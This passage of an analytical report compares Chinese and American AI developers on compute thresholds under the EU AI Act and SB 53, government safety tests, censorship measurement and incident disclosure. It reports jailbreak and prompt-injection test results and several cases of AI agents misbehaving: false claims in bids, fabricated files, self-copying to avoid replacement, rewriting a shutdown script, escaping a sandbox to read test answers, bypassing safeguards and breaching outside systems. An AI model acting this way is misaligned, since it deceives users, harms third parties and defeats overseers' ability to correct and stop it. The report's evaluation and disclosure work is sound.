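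The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The Code probably did not cause the difference, because the index scored models from the spring of 2025, before the Code was final. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

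### Which models cross the thresholds

Outsiders can estimate whether a model crosses these thresholds with the rule of thumb already used for V3:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the European threshold and 3% of California's. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead would give a figure about 18 times too high and wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

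The next table repeats the calculation for newer models. For Qwen3 it uses the largest version, which has 22 billion active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU threshold | Share of US states' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4, smaller | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2% |
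| DeepSeek V4, larger | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen3, largest | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The larger V4 model is too close to the European threshold for a rule-of-thumb estimate to show whether it exceeds it. The estimate also leaves out post-training and the extra computation for very long texts. Turning V3 into R1 added about 5% to the GPU-hours, and a similar addition would take V4 to about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. V4 therefore probably counts as a model with systemic risk, but DeepSeek's own records would be much better evidence.

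Those last few per cent affect how much European law requires of DeepSeek. If V4 is below the threshold and its licence qualifies as open-source, DeepSeek must have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. If V4 is above the threshold, DeepSeek must also provide technical documentation, notify the European Commission, test for systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The formula implies that Qwen3.8-Max, with 95 billion active parameters, would reach the European threshold at about 17.5 trillion training tokens and California's at about 175 trillion. Alibaba had used 36 trillion for Qwen3 more than a year earlier, so Qwen3.8-Max very likely exceeds the European threshold. If it also used 36 trillion, its training compute was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It seems implausible that it used enough tokens to reach California's threshold.

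Qwen4-Max would reach the European compute threshold if it were trained on about 23.5 trillion tokens, and California's if it were trained on about 235 trillion. Alibaba can't use the European open-source exemption even if the model is below the European threshold, because it has not released the weights.

The formula is of little use when a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold. One with 200 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁵, almost five times the threshold. Both are reasonable guesses for a large closed model, so outsiders have to rely on the developer to report that the model has crossed the threshold.

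A regulator that can see a developer's records can also estimate training compute by multiplying the chip-hours by the speed at which the chips ran. For V3, the published hours and the estimate above imply that each chip ran at about 340 trillion operations per second. That is roughly a third of an H800's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable for a large training run.

California's legislature seems to have noticed the difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. A threshold based partly on benchmark scores would be easier for outsiders to check, though developers and regulators could then argue over which benchmark to use.

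### Have Chinese firms complied?

Four documents would be good evidence that a Chinese developer had acted on these laws.

| Evidence | Where it would appear | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on the EU Code | The Commission's list | No major Chinese developer on the first list, in August 2025; later signatures unconfirmed |
| A summary of training content | The developer's website | Unconfirmed |
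| An authorised representative in the EU | The developer's appointment of the representative, which need not be public | Unconfirmed |
| A framework under SB 53 | The developer's website | Unconfirmed, and probably not yet required |

"Unconfirmed" means that there is no evidence either way. These entries do not represent searches that found nothing, let alone violations. A search for the training summaries would have to cover both companies' Chinese and English websites, and the Commission's list of signatories may have changed since 2025.

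NVIDIA marked the training-data fields for Qwen3.8-Max "Undisclosed". This is weak evidence that Alibaba had not published a European training summary by August, because NVIDIA could have used one to fill in those fields. But NVIDIA may not have looked for one, and Alibaba could have published it later.

SB 53 probably requires nothing of Alibaba or DeepSeek yet, since ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the law also covers developers that have started training such a model, and outsiders might not know about the training run. Alibaba's revenue is well above the law's $500 million threshold. DeepSeek's revenue is less clear, and if it was below the threshold, DeepSeek would only have to publish basic facts about such a model and report incidents, and would not face the law's civil penalties.

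DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy may be an indirect effect of European law. The policy is about "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, and its four risk areas closely match those in the Code. DeepSeek also published the policy as a summary, which the Code requires of signatories. The company would have reason to prepare, because V4 is so close to the European threshold. But DeepSeek describes the policy as internal, and it also refers to a Chinese framework, so the resemblance doesn't show that the company was trying to comply with the AI Act.

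### A developer that offers only weights

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has no chatbot, office or paying customers abroad but uploads a model to an American website. All three American states count making a model available for others to copy as "deploying" it. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the upload would therefore require a transparency report, at least where the state's law applies to the laboratory. The AI Act can also cover free downloads if the developer offers them in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers would struggle to argue that the release was not commercial.

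Regulators also need to find someone to hold responsible. The AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it places a model on the EU market. Open-source developers are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, so for a smaller open model from a Hangzhou laboratory, the AI Office would have to write to the laboratory itself, which might not reply. Chinese law also restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, which could give the laboratory a reason, or an excuse, to refuse.

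A court or regulator could still fine the imaginary laboratory, but collecting the fine would be difficult if the laboratory had no money or property that could be seized. Alibaba is much more exposed to enforcement because it sells cloud services abroad. DeepSeek is less exposed than Alibaba but more exposed than the laboratory, since it has foreign users but is a private company based in Hangzhou.

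The Commission could also order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. A hosting website might cooperate by removing the files, but people who had already downloaded copies would still have them.

Pressure from European customers may work better. A bank in Frankfurt that builds a product on Qwen has its own legal duties and needs to know the model's limits. It can refuse to use a model without adequate documentation, which gives a supplier that wants its business a reason to document the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a release and a European company still puts the model into a product there, that company can become responsible for the model and would then have to describe training data it has never seen.

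## What outside tests, regulators and incident reports have added

When Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on the model's cyber abilities, its safeguards or how easily an attacker could hijack it. In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, published results on all three. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's help. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers.

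### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two published at least six tests of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Chinese model | Tester and date | Main comparison models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
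| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on nearly every benchmark and much easier to jailbreak |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model at its release, heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier |
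| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Mixed results on safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | Earlier closed models | Four to seven months behind on cyber tasks |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind the US models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first and harshest of these reports, describes tests on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. In simulated offices, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents running on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with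 8% for the US models.

DeepSeek had reported a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as its competitors'. CAISI's figures imply a rate almost 12 times as high, though the two tests used different attacks and model versions. In an earlier test by the US technology company Cisco, DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%, according to CSIS.

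CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes that the DeepSeek report calls Chinese models "adversary AI". The politics could easily have influenced which weaknesses CAISI looked for and how it described them. But its later reports include results favorable to Chinese firms, which suggests it was not just looking for faults. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

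### Why DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about V4

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, performed about as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, and the disagreement comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
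|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 does well on the two public benchmarks and badly on the two whose tasks are not public. Developers may have trained on a public test, deliberately or not, so this pattern is a reason to trust the non-public scores more. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 also measure different skills. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, whereas a developer can see its results before choosing which ones to report.

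To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from the results. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model's capability equals the task's difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI then converts the capabilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. The 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiply the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

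The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's decision to weight five fields equally, including cyber tasks and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek's V4 report estimated a lag of three to six months, but only on reasoning tasks. Someone choosing a model for mathematics could reasonably consider V4 less than eight months behind the frontier.

### How far behind on cyberattacks?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. The institute gave GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

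On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models seem to be catching up, since UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The institute warns that this trend does not predict whether they will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

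A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might partly make up for its weaker performance.

UK AISI is part of a government that wants to protect its networks, but it also describes the benefits of open weights at some length. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The models' safeguards hardly slowed the tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

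UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark in its own report that month, so differences of two or three points mean little here.

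Kimi K3 never gained full control of the browser software, while the best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders watching for intruders, so completing the attack there is weak evidence that the model could do the same at a well-guarded company. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this. The company announced its limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

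### Who can test whom

The developer of an open-weight model can't block or monitor outside tests. Outsiders can also test a closed model through its website or API, but the developer can cut off their access. When researchers at the China Media Project, the publisher of Lingua Sinica, tried one of their jailbreaks for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots on ChatGPT, OpenAI terminated their accounts. That is a good sign for OpenAI's monitoring, but it also means that without OpenAI's permission, outsiders can't easily measure how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail.

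Testers need still more cooperation to find out what a closed model can do without its filters. For their cyber tests, CAISI and UK AISI used versions of the American models with the service's safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of American models therefore comes from tests the developers agreed to. DeepSeek and Z.ai gave up control over such tests when they released their models' weights, which led to some of the bad publicity about those models. Alibaba regained that control in November 2026 by not releasing the weights of Qwen4-Max.

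Differences in test conditions also affect the jailbreak comparisons. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as offered to the public, including the filters on the companies' services. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai and DeepSeek may add to their hosted versions. CAISI acknowledges that testing the hosted versions might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

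This comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 itself or buy access to an American model, because those are the products it would get, but it is a poor guide for someone choosing between Z.ai's chatbot and ChatGPT. For example, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models. Some of the gap with the American models could come from their filters and some from training, and the test doesn't separate the two.

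All these figures are too low as estimates of the risk from determined attackers, because CAISI only used prompts and did not test copies of the models with the refusals removed.

### Measurements of political censorship

Chinese law requires chatbots to avoid certain political content, but developers don't publish how often their models comply. CAISI measures this by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers agree with. In its September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models.

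The language of the question makes a large difference to how censored a model appears. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have concluded that Moonshot had hardly censored the model. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the September ones.

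The software firm Promptfoo found a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, with the model refusing or censoring about 85% of some 1,360 sensitive prompts, according to nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, a weak source because it is a newsletter post. This does not contradict CAISI's figures, because a model that refuses to discuss a protest counts as censored in Promptfoo's test even if it repeats no talking points. Promptfoo also picked prompts that were likely to trigger a refusal, so the 85% is not the share of ordinary political questions that R1 would refuse.

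A US government office decided which narratives count as misleading, and its published results include no equivalent test of whether American models favour American official positions. This limits what the comparison can show about political bias in general. It matters less when comparing Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in two languages, because the same testers applied the same standard to both.

Some Chinese benchmarks also mix politics with general knowledge. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) describes CMMLU, a collection of exam questions about China that developers use to test their models. Most of the questions cover subjects such as literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules, but a section called "security study" asks about China's military and US military strategy. If a developer publishes only its total CMMLU score, readers cannot tell how much of that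 score reflects official positions.

### Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown

On 30 September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models. The Straits Times version, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, reports at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their environment. Reuters did not run any tests itself. Most of the cases come from controlled experiments, many of which researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

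In an experiment from March 2026, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents bid for contracts from a simulated customer. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of the sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. American models behaved similarly.

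When the agents bid again after learning from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. That increase must be in a measure other than the share of sessions with a false claim, because a 20-point rise from either 84% or 88% would exceed 100%.

In another study, from December 2025, researchers gave 11 Chinese and American agents tasks with broken tools and missing files. Some agents guessed answers or fabricated files instead of reporting that they had failed. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary mistakes because the agents had information showing that the task had failed. A customer who relies on an agent's reports of its own work would find this more worrying than the false bids, because the contest gave the agents a reason to bid falsely.

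There is less evidence on how models respond to being shut down. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after it found information that it would be replaced. The researchers also tested American and French models, and no agent left the experiment or became impossible to stop. In a later test by Concordia AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes rewrote a shutdown script. That test at least gives a rate that another laboratory could try to reproduce.

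These studies are poor evidence of a difference between countries, since the American models mostly did the same things. They do add to the disclosure record, because the researchers, many of them working in China, published unflattering results about named products of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those three firms and Z.ai did not respond to Reuters' questions.

### What data-protection authorities found

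A model's weights don't show where a chatbot sends users' messages. DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company stores user data in China, and CSIS reported in early 2025 that the chatbot's login page contained code linked to China Mobile, which later became a DeepSeek shareholder. CSIS was arguing for a US ban on DeepSeek, so readers might want a less partisan source. Data-protection authorities are better placed to settle such questions because they can demand answers from the company.

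In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, why and on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China, and what it had used to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The exchange revealed very little about DeepSeek's data.

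South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got much further. DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app there in February 2025, while the commission investigated. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent personal data to firms in China and the United States without users' consent. It said DeepSeek had also sent what users typed into the chatbot, and information about their devices, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance.

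DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcano Engine to improve its service, and that it had stopped sending users' prompts there on 10 April. The commission told the company to have the transferred prompts deleted and to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores at the end of April. DeepSeek had not told its users about the transfers, and no outside test of the model could have revealed them.

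Both authorities had investigated OpenAI before DeepSeek's chatbot existed. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante blocked the service in Italy for about a month. OpenAI got it restored by explaining more about how it used personal data, adding a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and asking users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not reported the March 2023 breach to it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the Garante's findings may not be final. The Korean commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, over the March 2023 breach.

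OpenAI and DeepSeek both gave users more information only after a regulator had restricted or investigated their service. OpenAI first responded to Italy's Garante by negotiating, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied. But DeepSeek cooperated in Korea soon afterwards, which suggests that it had no fixed policy of refusing to deal with foreign regulators.

### American agents that broke into outside systems

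In 2026 several American developers disclosed that their agents had got into other people's computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In late August, OpenAI published a technical report on what the agents had done, and METR published an independent investigation.

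OpenAI deserves some credit for the detail it published, but Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the intrusion publicly. It did so four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so OpenAI could not yet have disclosed their role. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion, the public might have learned of it much later.

OpenAI was slower in another case. In August it learned that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health portal in June, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, between ten and 40 days after finding out. The portal's operators therefore didn't know to check for damage until at least ten weeks after the breach.

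Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) names Meta as another American firm with a similar breach. The article does not list Google, but it dates from early August, and the omission is not evidence that Google's agents never left a test environment.

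The American firms have also reported some attempts by outsiders to misuse their models. Anthropic said it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. Information about misuse of DeepSeek's models has come from the security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers found in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, The Business Times reports. DeepSeek could not have detected this use if the hackers were running downloaded weights.

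### What Chinese firms have reported

Chinese developers have disclosed a few incidents themselves, most of which stayed inside their own systems. DeepSeek said in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards to find answers. The company said it had tightened access controls.

Researchers working on ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, described a more serious case that became widely known in March. Without being told to, the agent connected from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, and there was no sign that it had established itself on the other machine. The outside connection makes this the closest Chinese equivalent to the American cases, but the account comes from the developers, and there is no victim's report to compare it with.

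Outsiders disclosed the main cases at Moonshot. In August, the US security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment and reached the internet. The Next Web (2026) explains that Frontier Security ran the test using software from UK AISI, although several news reports described it as a British government test. Someone had left the environment's internet connection open by mistake. Kimi K3 found it, downloaded the test answers and read the solution instead of working it out.

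The OECD's incident monitor, in *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), records no direct harm from the incident. The model did not attack anyone, so the case is milder than the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it seems to conflict with Reuters' conclusion, seven weeks later, that there was no evidence of a Chinese agent independently escaping to the wider internet. Reuters may not have counted it as an escape because the connection was already open.

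Moonshot's review in September concerned a jailbreak. Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, had got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. It did not establish whether the answers would have worked in practice. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that cites the BBC, gives the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Mindgard warns Moonshot about the weakness |
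| About a week later | Mindgard sends more information |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its findings, 47 days after the warning |
| Late September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot asks Mindgard for details |

Moonshot said it welcomed independent assessment and that its models usually refused such requests in its internal tests. It also criticised Mindgard for publishing, according to Ynet. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from the attention, but the dates support its decision to publish, because Moonshot apparently asked for details only after a journalist got involved. People who used Kimi in August could not have known that the company had received a warning.

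Chinese firms have published far fewer incidents in which an agent got into someone else's system. They may have had fewer. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such cases, and the cyber tests of Kimi K3 partly support him. American developers also had several of their incidents while testing how well their models could attack computers. A firm that runs fewer such tests gives its agents fewer chances to attack the wrong target. However, Kimi K3 reached the internet without any hacking skill, so using a weaker model does not fully protect against a careless setup.

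The other possibility is that Chinese firms have had incidents and not reported them. "Incidents might not be publicly reported," Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters. On 1 September, an official of China's internet regulator spoke of "extreme loss-of-control risks" in incidents that large technology companies had disclosed, without saying whether the companies were American or Chinese. The published record is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. If a Chinese AI agent attacked a foreign company, the attack might well become public anyway, as the one on Hugging Face did, because the victim could announce it. A Chinese company or ministry that was attacked might tell only the authorities.

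## Why the firms are hard to compare, and what silence shows

As with incidents, it is unclear which safety tests firms leave unreported. Some of the apparent difference between two firms comes from how observers compare them rather than from secrecy.

### Different readers, products and languages

Alibaba files a security assessment of its chatbot with China's internet regulator, while Anthropic publishes its system cards. Someone who compares only public documents will find much more from Anthropic. That comparison is a fair measure of what the public gets, but it can't show which company tested more. American firms also send some reports only to officials, such as the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California.

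The two companies also release different ranges of models. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 covers one underlying model that it sells as two products, whereas Alibaba releases Qwen models in dozens of sizes. Wan and colleagues score one flagship per company, which suits Anthropic but leaves out Alibaba's small models, which run on a desktop computer and which far more people can use. SemiAnalysis counted every release, which marks Alibaba down for each untested variant. Counting model families would be fairer, with a separate test for any version that its developer trained differently.

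An English-only search is likely to make Chinese firms look more secretive than they are, because language makes their disclosures easier to miss. DeepSeek put its risk policy in the transparency centre of its website, where IT之家 found it under a Chinese title. A reader who looked for it alongside a new model, where OpenAI puts its safety results, would have missed it. Even a national body can go largely unnoticed. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes and whose leading figures include a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Four months later, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) noted in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that little had been publicly reported about it.

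Releasing model weights openly makes it harder to decide whose disclosure counts. The public knows a fair amount about how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behaves without filters, but this knowledge comes from outside tests of the weights. Z.ai therefore does badly in a comparison of what developers publish, but much better in one that counts everything the public can find out.

### What Anthropic disclosed when it sold shares

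A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts and the risks to its business. In the United States it does this in a registration statement, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had been a private company until then, so its filing gives a good idea of what a private AI developer does not have to publish.

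The 2025 figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which describes a draft. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) gives the revenue and loss for 2026. The cash figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the newsletter writer thezvi.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| Operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion |
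| Of these, computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion |
| Net loss, 2025 | $42 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $80.7 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion |

The net losses are misleading without an explanation. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, which made up $72.4 billion of the net loss in the first half of 2026. thezvi considers Anthropic profitable for most purposes, because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months.

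The computing figure is more useful, but it isn't comparable with DeepSeek's published training cost. Anthropic's $7.33 billion is about 1,300 times the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave for training V3. Anthropic's figure covers a whole company's computing for a year, presumably including the cost of answering customers' queries, while DeepSeek's covers one training run at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek has published the chip-hours for one model but no company accounts, and the total in Anthropic's published accounts doesn't show how much computing went into any particular Claude model.

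Anthropic also had to describe its contracts. It agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, stopped naming its computing supplier to the transparency index in 2025. The total of Anthropic's commitments is less certain, with Reuters putting it at $518 billion and thezvi at roughly $800 billion after the public filing. The later estimate probably includes more contracts, since Anthropic was still signing and changing agreements with SpaceX in October.

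Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, of which 93 cover risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that models could "resist shutdown" and take actions their users did not intend. Anthropic also warned that models which help with its own research could make new models improve faster than it can test them. The quoted passages describe what could happen but give no rates. Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek V4 gives the rate at which the model rewrote a shutdown script. On this subject, the report that a private Chinese company commissioned is more useful to a tester than a listed American company's warnings to investors. Anthropic's system cards are a better place to look for its test results than the filing.

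A company can disclose many risks without being candid about them. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and a company is harder to sue over a problem it has warned investors about. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its risks in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX and Anthropic were following the same law. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety.

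The filing gives more detail on who can overrule whom, which matters because a risk policy depends on the people who apply it. Reuters reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters. A separate trust is due to elect most of the directors, but thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. DeepSeek's registry records show that Liang Wenfeng holds a majority stake, but not whether anyone there could stop him from releasing a model.

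### Ownership or nationality?

OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft registration in June 2026. This lets the company prepare a share sale without publishing its accounts or risk disclosures (The Paypers, *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, 2026). For now, officials can read the filing but the public can't, as with Alibaba's security assessment. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company".

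The public therefore learns about OpenAI's finances largely from leaks. In October, according to The Paypers, an unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors an annualised revenue figure of $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. The figure may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it against accounts.

| Company | Status in December 2026 | What the public can read about its finances |
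|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Listed since November 2026 | A prospectus with accounts, contracts and risks |
| xAI (US) | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus |
| OpenAI (US) | Private | Company statements and leaks |
| Alibaba (China) | Listed | Annual reports on the whole group |
| Z.ai and MiniMax (China) | Listed since January 2026 | Prospectuses with spending, losses, computing and legal risks |
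| DeepSeek (China) | Private | Registry records and the cost of one training run |

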